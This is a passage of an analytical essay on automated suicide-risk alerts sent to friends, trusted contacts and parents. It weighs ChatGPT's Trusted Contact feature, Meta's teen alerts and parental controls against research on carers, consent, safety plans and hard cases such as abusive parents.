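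In a later study, *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (2011), the same team found that closeness can make it harder to see what is happening, say anything or look for outside help. Some people fear intruding or damaging the relationship. Christabel Owens, who led the study, said in a statement quoted by HCPLive that even experienced doctors find it hard to judge whether someone is at imminent risk, and that families have "no training and little public information to guide them".

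Alerts could help people who would otherwise miss a sign. In *Psychiatric and Psychosocial Factors of Suicide Decedents and Survivor of Suicide Loss*, a study from Incheon, South Korea, most of the people who died had shown a warning sign, but only a fifth of the bereaved had recognised one. Common signs included emotional changes (72%), changes in eating (67%) and frequent talk about death or suicide (54%). These signs are much easier to interpret after a death, though, since many people who are upset or eating badly are not suicidal. An alert doesn't remove this ambiguity, and a friend who receives one may still be too frightened to phone.

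An alert can also change how guilty someone feels after a death. Weakley, who defended Radar, dreaded missing a friend's tweet, and alerts would reassure people with that fear. But someone who finds an unread alert in their inbox after a death may blame themselves for years, whereas if they had only missed the post, they could tell themselves that they didn't know. *Technology for Our Future* cites the criticism that aiming for zero suicides makes every death look like a health professional's failure, and alerts could make each death look like a friend's failure too.

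Blaming a recipient for not acting on an alert would usually be unfair. A recipient who was asleep didn't know about the danger. One who had received eleven false alarms might reasonably doubt the twelfth alert and learn too late that it was true. The sender knew this could happen when it chose whom to alert, so it should say clearly that recipients are not responsible for keeping the flagged person alive.

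### The burden of looking after someone

If an alert is correct, supporting the person afterwards may be harder than making the first phone call. *Caring for a friend or family member who has experienced suicidal behaviour* (Marshall, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) combined 19 studies of people who supported someone with suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. In 13 of these studies, carers described watching the person closely for signs of danger. One mother crept into her daughter's room to see whether the blankets were moving, and often went home at lunchtime to check on her. Other carers said they were exhausted or couldn't sleep.

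Many carers did not know what to say or do, and some felt guilty that they had failed to prevent the suicidal behaviour. Those who looked for professional help could face long waits, and one found six-month waiting lists the day after a suicide attempt. Some were greatly relieved to share responsibility with professionals, and one carer described a relative's hospital admission as "a moment of rest".

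These studies probably exaggerate the burden on a typical recipient, because most of the carers were close relatives and many were looking after someone who had been in hospital or had attempted suicide. A former classmate can usually step back after making a call, but a partner or parent may not be able to, and an alert could start months of worry for them. *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men* notes that women are much more likely than men to become informal carers, so they may also do more of the work that follows an alert.

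Helping can also damage the relationship, so someone who acts on an alert may lose the contact that let them help. One student in Marshall and colleagues' review told a suicidal friend's family about the danger, and the friend felt betrayed. According to Scientific American, researchers have found that people sometimes block friends who report their posts, which makes those friends less willing to report another post.

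Support may reduce the strain on people caring for someone who has attempted suicide. Maple, Wayland and colleagues (2021) surveyed 435 people online for *Predictors of Caregiver Burden Among Carers of Suicide Attempt Survivors*. Carers tended to feel less burdened if they were confident about supporting the person and thought they had received adequate support themselves. The survey can't show whether confidence and support reduced the burden, since people in an easier situation may also feel more confident.

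### What the sender owes the recipient

Whoever sends an alert asking a friend to help should also support that friend. *Viewpoint*, an article about involving carers in suicide prevention, points out that relatives don't receive the training that doctors and nurses do, and discusses a proposal to assess relatives' skills and teach them any they lack. No one could do this for every follower of a Twitter account, which is another reason to alert only a few people who have agreed to it.

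Besides getting recipients' informed consent, the sender should suggest in each alert what to say and whom to call in an emergency. Facebook already offered suggested wording to people worried about a friend, and Radar gave its subscribers sensible tips. Recipients also need someone to talk to when they don't know what to do, ideally at any hour, and after a crisis or a death.

Nobody has tested whether such support improves how recipients respond to contact alerts. It could matter most when a recipient panics. *Technology for Our Future* cites an argument that hospitals sometimes detain patients because staff can't bear the anxiety of letting them go. A friend who is alone when an alert arrives at 3 a.m. may call the police for the same reason. A trained listener could help them decide whether phoning the user would be enough.

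## Contacts chosen in advance by the user

Radar's critics wanted alerts that both people had agreed to. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, introduced such alerts on 7 May 2026. Adult users can name another adult for the company to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents this as an extension of the notifications that parents of teenage users could already get. The company first raised the idea the previous August, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. Some families of users who died have sued the company.

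Like Radar, ChatGPT's software looks for signs of danger in what someone types and prompts an untrained person to get in touch. But ChatGPT conversations are private rather than posted to followers, so nobody can defend an alert by saying the friend could have read the words anyway. That privacy may also strengthen the case for telling someone, because no friend will come across the chat by chance.

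NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended a helpline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop. An alert might have told her parents, friend or therapist in time, but only if she had been willing to name one of them as a contact.

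### From nomination to alert

Trusted Contact works in five steps:

1. The user enters one person's name and email address in ChatGPT's settings, and preferably a phone number too. Both people must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. They have one week to accept, and nothing happens unless they do.
3. If software detects a possible serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
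4. A small team of trained staff reviews the case. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

ChatGPT's message to the contact begins by saying that the user "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*. Radar's emails used almost the same words, but ChatGPT's contact can then read that the user has discussed suicide. The contact never sees the chat, so an alert about suicidal thoughts shouldn't also reveal the user's debts or an affair, for example. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe and links to advice on talking to the user.

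At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm that signals a serious concern. Its help page now refers to suicide instead. It is unclear whether talk of self-harm without suicidal intent can still trigger an alert.

A user can remove their trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings at any time, and ChatGPT then notifies the contact. A contact who wants to leave the role must write to OpenAI's support staff, and removal can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. The user learns only that the person is unable to be their contact at this time, not why. If someone declines an invitation, the same user can't invite them again.

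This arrangement meets most of the conditions for valid consent to an alert. It does less to establish consent to scanning, because OpenAI scanned users' conversations for signs of suicidal intent before the feature existed. Someone who never names a contact avoids the alerts, but their conversations may still be scanned.

### How many users show signs of suicidal intent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. NPR calculated that the first figure amounts to 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million weekly users.

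These figures measure what people write, not how many are in danger. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives and that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

If human reviewers spent ten minutes on each of those 1.35 million people, OpenAI would need about 5,600 full-time reviewers, or about 110 if only 2% of these users had chosen a contact. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either few people at risk have enrolled, the software sends reviewers only a small share of these conversations, or the reviews are very quick.

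### Can people bind their later selves?

Naming a contact in advance resembles making a psychiatric advance directive, a document in which people with mental illness state which treatments they would want or refuse in a future crisis. Many directives also name someone to speak for the patient.

A Ulysses contract goes further by letting a psychiatric patient ask doctors to treat them in a future episode even if the patient refuses at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he later begs to be let go.

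Supporters of these contracts argue that the earlier decision better expresses the person's values. Someone who has been through several episodes of mania may know exactly how their judgement will fail next time. Doctors who follow that person's instructions are relying on the patient's own judgement instead of replacing it with theirs. In a survey of 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, 82% endorsed the idea (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

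However, a later refusal can be reasonable. A man who named his wife as his contact might learn months later that she mocks him to her friends. Before doctors apply a Ulysses contract, somebody should check that the patient is in the state the contract describes. Trusted Contact has no such check. OpenAI's reviewers assess whether a conversation is dangerous, not whether the user can still decide who should know.

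Trusted Contact doesn't hold users to their earlier choice, as a Ulysses contract would, because they can remove the contact even during a crisis. It is unclear from OpenAI's published steps whether removing the contact also stops an alert that reviewers are already considering.

The user's earlier choice of contact still has some force because it stands unless the user changes it. Someone who is exhausted and ambivalent may leave the settings alone, so the feature could still work for them, though it could fail for someone determined to keep the contact away. Removing a contact may also alarm that person. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* explains that the removed contact gets a brief notification, and a sister who receives one at 3 a.m. may well phone to ask what is going on.

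OpenAI could strengthen a user's commitment to her chosen contact by delaying each removal for a day. This would help a user who knows that she pushes people away when depressed, but harm one who has just discovered that her contact is dangerous. Users could choose between immediate and delayed removal when they enrol, although a controlling partner might then insist on the delay. Without evidence on how often people remove a contact during a crisis, immediate removal seems the safer default.

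### What the warning lets the user do

ChatGPT warns users before an alert, which answers one of the main objections to Radar, its secrecy. It sends a conversation for human review only after telling the user that it may notify the contact. The warning therefore also tells users that a stranger may read what they wrote, and some will mind that more than the alert.

The best outcome is that the user phones the contact before the reviewers have finished and explains things in their own words, so the alert adds little. Someone whose conversation was about a character in a novel could tell the contact to expect a mistaken message. However, OpenAI describes no button for objecting to a particular alert, so a user who wants to prevent one can seemingly do so only by removing the contact.

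A warning also gives people a chance to hide their suicidal thoughts. They might tell the chatbot that they were joking or switch to another company's product. An operator could prevent this only by alerting contacts secretly, which might discourage more disclosures than it preserved.

The day after Trusted Contact launched, the Indian broadcaster NDTV raised the familiar concern that users might censor themselves. The psychiatrist Samir Parikh told NDTV that therapists use discretion in deciding when and how to involve someone else, ideally always with consent. Trusted Contact users have consented in advance, but the software and reviewers can't ask the questions a therapist would ask to judge whether it is a good time to involve the contact.

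Self-censorship should be less common than under Radar, since only people who have chosen a contact need to worry about alerts. It could still affect the people the feature is for, because someone who names a contact in good faith may later hold back to avoid upsetting that person, like the chatbot users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues who didn't want to burden others.

### The contact list in a safety plan

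Clinicians have long asked suicidal patients to decide in advance whom they would contact. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe a safety plan as a written document that a patient and clinician prepare together. It lists warning signs, ways to cope, people who can support the patient, emergency contacts and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. They note that telling someone to call a helpline is not a safety plan.

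In the widely used safety plan by psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the patient first tries to cope alone, then seeks out people or places that provide distraction. If that isn't enough, the patient asks a friend or relative for help, and then a professional. The plan can therefore include people who are good company but whom the patient would not want to tell about suicidal thoughts. Trusted Contact lets the user list only one person and skips the earlier steps, starting with the request for help.

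| Arrangement | Who helps prepare it | Who acts in a crisis | Whether the person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric advance directive | Often a clinician or relative | Clinicians, sometimes with a chosen representative | Depends on local law |
| Ulysses contract | Usually a clinician | Clinicians | No, once the agreed conditions apply |
| Safety plan | A clinician | The person, who calls someone on the list | Yes, by not calling |
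| Trusted Contact | The user and contact, with OpenAI's written advice | OpenAI, then the contact | Probably, by removing the contact in time |

The evidence for safety plans is fairly good. In *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (2018), Stanley, Brown and colleagues studied 1,640 patients who came to the emergency departments of nine American veterans' hospitals because of suicidal concerns. Five hospitals offered safety planning and follow-up phone calls, and the other four offered usual care. Within six months, 3.0% of patients at the five hospitals showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the other four. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap. In *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021), Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues pooled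 six studies and found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, but no effect on suicidal thoughts.

These results are encouraging for contacts chosen in advance, but they don't show that naming a contact helped. Patients also made their homes safer, learned to recognise a crisis and, in the veterans' study, got calls from staff. A feature that includes only the contact list may provide much less of the benefit, or none.

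With Trusted Contact, OpenAI can contact the friend even if the patient can't bring themselves to call, which a paper safety plan can't do. It isn't clear that patients want this. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. She says in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) that they wanted to choose a trusted contact while they were thinking clearly. But she describes the contact as somebody "they could reach out to", which sounds closer to a safety plan than to an automatic alert.

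A user could choose a contact with a clinician's help while making a safety plan. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that a chatbot can't replace the process in which a trained professional helps a patient decide whom to name. Most people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were already receiving clinical care, so many of them could ask a clinician for this help.

### People with nobody to name

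Some people have no one they trust, so a feature that requires users to name contacts can't help them. Others have people around them but can't imagine asking any of them. Lockman says people seriously thinking about suicide often believe others would be better off without them. Rottenberg had loving parents and a close friend but told none of them. She might have refused to name anyone, or she might have agreed a year earlier, when she was well.

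The operator could offer such users a trained stranger instead of a friend. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that passes signs of risk to clinicians. Of 650 users with clinical symptoms, 26.5% generated at least one risk alert within 30 days. Enough clinicians can handle alerts at that rate, but a volunteer friend would soon be worn out. These users were using a chatbot for psychological support, so ordinary ChatGPT users would presumably set off far fewer alerts.

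Other large chatbots did less. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed company policies as of February 2026 and found that most companies relied on crisis resources, such as a banner from Anthropic's Claude or a redirection by Google's Gemini. They knew of no company that connected users at risk of suicide directly with human support. Facebook likewise left flagged users to contact a friend themselves.

Naming only one contact is a weakness even for users with several close friends. Suppose a contact has a 60% chance of seeing an alert within an hour. If a second contact had the same chance, independent of the first, the chance that at least one would see it in that time would rise to 84%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since friends in the same time zone tend to be asleep at the same time. A second contact also doubles the number of people who learn about the user's suicidal thoughts, so naming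 a second contact should be optional.

### When the contact becomes the wrong person

A well-chosen contact may become a bad choice within months, for example after a break-up, when most people probably won't think about the setting. OpenAI tells users how to replace a contact but describes no regular reminder to review the choice. Asking users each year whether to keep their contact would catch some outdated choices, and the question could come at a calm time.

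To replace a contact or even change their phone number, a user must remove the contact and send a new invitation. The alerts don't work until the person accepts.

Telling contacts that they have been removed can be useful when the contact is kind, but it creates a problem when the contact is abusive. A woman preparing to leave her partner can't quietly take him off the list, because ChatGPT will notify him. He could also have pressed her to enrol, and would know from the invitation that she had. OpenAI could reduce this danger by letting users remove a contact silently, but a caring friend would then not learn of the removal, which can be a warning sign.

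There is no evidence yet of how often any of this happens. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbots, notes that a young person's guardian may invade their privacy or even be the person harming them. Adults have more freedom to choose, but some choose under pressure. OpenAI doesn't offer the feature in business and university workspaces, which at least makes it harder for an employer to ask staff to enrol.

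### Low uptake and false alarms

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use Trusted Contact. In September 2026 a spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to NPR's reporter, her editor or several other users she asked. A colleague created a new account and saw nothing about it. When they asked the voice version of ChatGPT about the feature, it first suggested that they might be thinking of another app.

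The feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations. Raila said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone who is typing seems suicidal and very distressed. That is better than never mentioning it, but it is a bad time to start the setup. Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. Even if the user completes them, the contact has to notice and accept the invitation.

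Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Platforms could do this with a prompt when people open an account, much as a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact. The prompt should be easy to skip and should explain what the contact will be told. Otherwise, people might, out of habit, name a relative they would never tell about suicidal thoughts.

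Because users must choose a contact before the software can alert anyone, low uptake greatly limits what the feature can achieve. If 2% of the people with worrying conversations had an active contact, the software would send no alert about the other 1.3 million or so each week, however well it worked. But the number of alerts isn't a good measure of success, because a few thousand messages to well-chosen friends could do more good than a million to whoever happens to follow an account.

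A false alarm may also strain a friendship more than a stranger's mistake would. If a woman writes crime fiction with ChatGPT, mistaken alerts could frighten her oldest friend several times a year. He may start to doubt the alerts, or doubt her when she says she is fine. Human review should prevent many of these mistakes, and the alert includes a warning that it may not reflect how she feels. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts it has sent or how many were mistaken, and there seems to be no independent evaluation.

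Even an accurate alert can hurt, for instance if a friend learns that someone he speaks to every day confided in a chatbot instead. OpenAI suggests that the two people talk before the invitation is sent, which is probably the best protection against both problems. One of its sample sentences is a request to check in by phone. The friends could also agree on when he should call the emergency services. The alert advises him to call them if he is worried about her immediate safety, but she may not want police at her door if the alert was triggered by a chapter in her novel.

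## Alerts to parents about teenagers

OpenAI lets only adults choose a trusted contact. If ChatGPT's software finds signs that a teenager is in danger, the company may alert a parent instead, and Meta now does the same on Instagram and Facebook. A parent is the obvious person to tell but, unlike an adult's trusted contact, isn't someone the teenager chose.

People generally accept more interference with a child than with an adult, because a child is still learning to judge risks and to see that a bad week will pass. These abilities develop gradually, so a rule that treats everyone under 18 alike will be wrong about some of them. A 17-year-old may know better than any company what an alert would lead to at home, while many 13-year-olds would not.

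Parents, unlike Twitter followers, are also responsible for keeping the child safe. They usually arrange medical treatment, and they can stay in the next room all night. If a company noticed that a teenager was in danger and told nobody, and the teenager then died, few parents would accept the teenager's privacy as an excuse.

Teenagers still have a claim to confidentiality, partly because their growing independence deserves respect and partly because they will tell a counsellor less if they expect their parents to hear all of it. Counsellors therefore usually promise privacy with an exception for serious danger. That exception is probably the best argument for alerting parents. But a counsellor can ask what things are like at home before phoning anyone, which a reviewer reading a flagged chat can't do.

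A young Australian in a focus group for *Online Safety When Considering Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content* (La Sala, Sabo and colleagues, 2025) said that people who feel like a burden may find it easier to post online than to tell a friend or a mental health practitioner. With an alert, an adult would find out anyway, which could be a relief to the teenager or the very thing they were trying to avoid.

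### Meta's alerts

Meta began with alerts about searches, announcing in February 2026 that Instagram would notify parents if a teenager repeatedly tried to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. The terms include phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to harm themselves, and the words "suicide" and "self-harm", according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Instagram already blocked such searches and showed helplines instead. CBS News noted that Meta did not say how many searches prompt an alert, only that it takes "a few".

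A search is weaker evidence of suicide risk than a post, because people look things up for many reasons. A teenager who is worried about a friend may search for the same words several times in one evening. Meta accepts that it will sometimes notify parents without real cause, but it wants to avoid sending so many alerts that they become less useful. Meta doesn't mention human review of searches.

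In July Meta added alerts about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones. A person reviews every chat the system flags, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Reviewers can therefore stop an alert about an obvious joke, but a remark that only might be a joke still triggers one. This policy is sensible if a false alarm leads to an awkward conversation, but much less so if the parent punishes the teenager.

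A parent who opens a search alert sees that their teenager has repeatedly tried to search for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, and can then view expert advice on how to talk about it. The chat alert leaves out the teenager's exact words, according to Constantin's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* (2026). But parents can separately see the general topics their child has discussed with Meta AI over the previous seven days, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026). Self-harm can be one of those topics, as Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking* explains. A parent may therefore learn that the subject came up even if a reviewer decided against sending an alert.

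Both kinds of alert started in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Instagram's search alerts have been available worldwide since 13 August, and Meta said the chat alerts would follow by the end of the year. In Australia, which bans under-16s from social media, the chat alerts cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Capital Brief's *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts*. In late October Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

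Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive these alerts. Both the parent and the teenager must agree to supervision. Either can end it at any time, and Instagram then notifies the other. Supervising parents can limit screen time and see whom the teenager follows, but they can't read the teenager's messages. The teenager can preview what the parent sees.

Teenagers have far more say in these alerts than the people Radar scanned did, but their consent may be weaker than it looks. A parent who pays for the phone can make supervision a condition of having one. A teenager may also have agreed to supervision when it involved little more than a time limit. Meta notified supervised teenagers before the search alerts began, which isn't the same as asking for their consent. Meta does not describe warning teenagers before it sends a particular alert, although ChatGPT gives such a warning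 to adults who have a trusted contact.

### ChatGPT's notifications and monitoring apps

OpenAI began notifying parents in September 2025. Its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that a small team of trained people reviews possible signs of self-harm and contacts the parent if it finds acute distress. OpenAI also said it was working out when to call the emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

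According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI may now notify parents about signs of disordered eating as well as self-harm, or tell them that it has deactivated their teenager's account over conversations about violence. Parents get a brief description of the type of concern but no transcript. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that notifications were expected hours after a worrying conversation, which could be too late in a sudden crisis.

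A parent and teenager must first link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. This gives some choice to a teenager who trusts only one parent, but nobody else gets the alert if the linked parent is asleep. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent.

Critics quoted by Bitdefender object that teenagers at risk may refuse to link their accounts. Bark, whose app scans children's devices for parents, makes the same complaint about Instagram. *Here's What You Need to Know About Instagram Supervision* (Zapal, 2022), a post on Bark's blog, points out that the child must approve supervision and can remove it. Bark benefits from this argument, but the difference is real, because a parent can install a monitoring app on a child's phone without needing the child to accept an invitation.

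Alerts to parents may damage a teenager's trust in them. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star, with complaints that the apps damaged relationships with parents. Children who resent an app are more likely to review it, so this figure doesn't measure the share of families harmed, but it does suggest that parents shouldn't expect a child to welcome monitoring.

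| Alert | What sets it off | Human review | Teenager's agreement | What the parent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, searches | A few searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | None described | Needed for supervision | That the searches happened |
| Meta, AI chats | Signs of possible suicide or self-harm risk | Every flagged chat | Needed for supervision | That there may be a risk, without the exact words |
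| ChatGPT | A serious self-harm concern, among others | Trained reviewers | Needed to link accounts | The type of concern, without a transcript |
| Monitoring apps | Varies; some scan texts, browsing and social media | Varies | A parent may act alone | Varies; may include the message itself |

### What child-safety and suicide-prevention groups said

Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center called Meta's search alerts "a meaningful step forward". Vicki Shotbolt, who runs the British organisation Parent Zone, thought they would give parents more peace of mind. Larry Magid of the American nonprofit ConnectSafely advocated the chat alerts, arguing that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know if their child may be in danger.

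Meta published these three endorsements in its own announcements, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion. The Cyberbullying Research Center has also helped Meta write prompts for parents to use when talking to their children about AI. Outside Meta's announcements, the online-safety charity SWGfL welcomed measures that make parents more aware of risks (*Instagram Releases Alerts for Parents When Teens Search for Self-Harm/ Suicide Terms*).

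The strongest criticism came from the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that Molly Russell's family set up after her death. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, warned that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the alerts would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared", according to the BBC's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search for self-harm and suicide content*. Molly's father, Ian Russell, imagined a parent at work getting a message that their child is thinking of ending their life. He doubted that advice attached to the message would help a panicking parent.

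Meta's search alert is milder than the one Russell imagined, but a frightened parent could easily take it to mean the same thing. The mostly kind responses in the MMGuardian survey are somewhat reassuring, but a parent who had no idea anything was wrong may react quite differently.

Other critics objected more to what Meta had not done than to the alerts. Ged Flynn of Papyrus, a charity that works to prevent youth suicide, welcomed steps to involve parents but said that Meta was "neglecting the real issue", according to DESIblitz. He said parents don't want to be warned after their children have searched for harmful content, and don't want algorithms feeding it to their children. The children's rights group 5Rights wanted Meta to make its systems suitable for children by design. Burrows cited his foundation's research, which found that Instagram still recommended material about depression,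 suicide and self-harm to vulnerable young people. Meta says this research misrepresents its efforts.

Burrows also called the announcement "cynically timed". Ortutay (2026) reported that it came while Meta was on trial in two cases over harm to children. The timing may be evidence of Meta's motives, but not of whether the alerts help. Meta could both alert parents and stop recommending harmful posts. The critics' point is strongest where an alert replaces a safer product, because a parent then has to deal with distress that the platform may have helped cause.

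### What teenagers in Milwaukee thought

For *Perceptions of Alerts Issued by Social Media Platforms*, Laestadius, Craig and Campos-Castillo (2021) interviewed 42 Latinx adolescents aged 13 to 17 through a community organisation in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in June and July 2019. They asked how the teenagers would feel if a social media app automatically alerted an adult when "you or your friends" posted about self-harm, and who that adult should be.

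Most welcomed the idea. They said that teenagers often post about their struggles and get no response, that parents often don't know how their children feel, and that an alert could bring help before things got worse. Few had general privacy concerns, and those who did mostly wanted to tell an adult themselves. Nobody said they would stop posting, though a few thought others might.

The teenagers' main worry was false alarms. Ariona, 14, said she and her friends might joke about wanting to kill themselves after a hard test, and that parents might take it far too seriously. Pablo, 17, wondered what would happen if the algorithm was wrong and ambulances turned up outside the house.

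Parents were the most popular recipients, but only if they would respond well. Some participants preferred the emergency services, which they generally considered safe and knowledgeable, though excessive for less serious posts. Alerts to schools raised the strongest privacy concerns. Jaden, 16, feared that staff who didn't understand the situation would label a student, who would then have to spend years there with everyone watching.

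These answers favour alerts, but they came from one summer programme and concerned a hypothetical system. The researchers didn't select participants who had harmed themselves, so they may have missed the views of the teenagers most likely to set off an alert. The question's wording may also have raised support, since it is easier to want an adult told about a friend than about yourself. A guardian had to consent to each interview, which could have kept out some teenagers with hostile parents.

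None of the participants objected to a company analysing or storing information about their mental health. Laestadius and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have known the risks. They recommend asking teenagers in advance whether they want alerts about self-harm and who should get them, and asking again as their preferences and trusted adults change.

### What parents and experts want

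Yu and colleagues asked adults a similar question about AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character such as a friend or romantic partner. For their main study, they interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology between May and August 2025. Participants read excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.ai, then said what worried them and what should happen next.

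Parents tended to react to single events. One wanted a text immediately if her child wrote a suicidal message, and another wanted to hear about "even the most minor" conversation. Many also wanted alerts about sex, drugs or bullying. Experts looked for patterns over time, and most preferred to involve parents only in a crisis. One expert predicted that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged everything for their parents. Another would involve parents last, because strict rules could backfire with teenagers.

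The two groups disagreed less about suicide than about any other topic. One expert said that a platform should report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would suggest a hotline after a passing mention and notify the parents if a pattern developed. Both groups wanted alerts to explain the concern and help parents talk about it, without including raw transcripts.

Meta's chat alerts are closer to what the parents wanted, since an ambiguous remark can trigger one. OpenAI's original standard of acute distress is closer to the experts' position. Yu and colleagues asked for opinions and didn't test any alerts, so their study can't show which approach works better. Their sample was also small and included no teenagers, although teenagers had supplied the conversations.

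### Three hard cases

Alerting a parent suits a teenager whose parents are kind but haven't noticed that anything is wrong. It is harder to decide whether alerts to parents should remain the default when the company doesn't know what the parents are like.

**An abusive parent.** John, a 14-year-old in Milwaukee, said that an alert "wouldn't be good" if the parent was abusive. It could be disastrous for a boy who wants to die because his father beats him. His father would learn from it that he has been confiding in someone or something, and may want to find out what he said. The boy has to agree to supervision, but this offers little protection, because he may be too frightened to refuse it, or to end it when Instagram would notify his father.

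A reviewer who reads that the boy is afraid to go home should contact a crisis or child protection service instead. Neither Meta nor OpenAI describes such an exception. Some teenagers might learn to claim abuse to stop an alert, but their case would still reach a professional. Search alerts are harder to fix, since a reviewer can't learn anything about the father from a few blocked searches.

Suppose a girl who is not out at home tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her parents would never accept that she is gay. An alert that leaves out her words doesn't reveal that she is gay, but her parents will ask why she is suicidal and may search her phone. The parents interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted enough context to know how to respond, but here that context would endanger the girl by revealing her sexuality. Some of those parents also worried that AI companions would promote values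 that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexual identity.

One expert suggested that alerts include a level of risk and advice on how to discuss the problem. Parents would then know how urgently their teenager needs them without knowing why. The alert could also include a request not to search the teenager's phone, though some parents would ignore it.

Bri, 17, told Laestadius and colleagues that some Latino families can't talk about mental health because they see it as a weakness. Lucy, 14, had a friend whose parents got angry and blamed her when she mentioned depression. Lucy thought it would be better to tell a teacher or the emergency services.

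I would be too quick to conclude from this that such parents should hear nothing.

Parents who might blame their daughter for being depressed aren't necessarily dangerous. She may need their permission or money to see a therapist, and they can keep her company and make the house safer that night. Telling them is probably still right if she is in serious danger, but the advice sent with the alert matters more than it would in another family. It should be written in the language the parents speak at home and make clear that depression is an illness and that blaming her can make it worse. For milder distress, a helpline or another adult may be a better start.

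### Alternatives to telling a parent first

The teenager could choose another adult, such as an aunt or a sports coach, to receive the alerts. Meta AI already encourages teenagers in distress to approach a parent or another trusted adult, but neither Meta nor OpenAI lets them nominate such an adult for alerts. Having that choice would help in all three hard cases, if the teenager had somebody to name.

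Letting teenagers choose an adult other than a parent to receive alerts also has risks. A 14-year-old might name an adult who is grooming her, so somebody would have to check the choice. An aunt, for example, may be unable to authorise treatment, or may feel obliged to tell the parents anyway. Parents could reasonably be angry to learn that a company had told someone else that their child was suicidal. One compromise is to let the teenager add a second adult with the parents' knowledge, and to leave the parents out only if a reviewer finds signs that they are a danger. A controlling parent could still veto the second adult, so teenagers would also need a confidential way to tell the company that home isn't safe.

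A chatbot could match its response to the seriousness of the warning sign. After a vague remark, it could show a helpline and encourage the teenager to talk to someone. Repeated or more specific statements would lead to an alert to parents, and an immediate threat to life would justify calling the emergency services. This would spare families many false alarms and give teenagers some privacy to talk about sadness.

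But software can recognise a pattern only if the company keeps a record of earlier conversations, so reducing alerts this way could increase surveillance. A crisis can also develop within hours, so the software could wait for a second sign that never comes. If a teenager describes an explicit plan, it should therefore skip the early steps. When there is time, the chatbot could warn the teenager before an alert and offer help with telling a parent, which is what the few privacy-minded teenagers in Milwaukee wanted. But a warning gives the teenager time to hide or leave home, so it would be a poor idea in an emergency.

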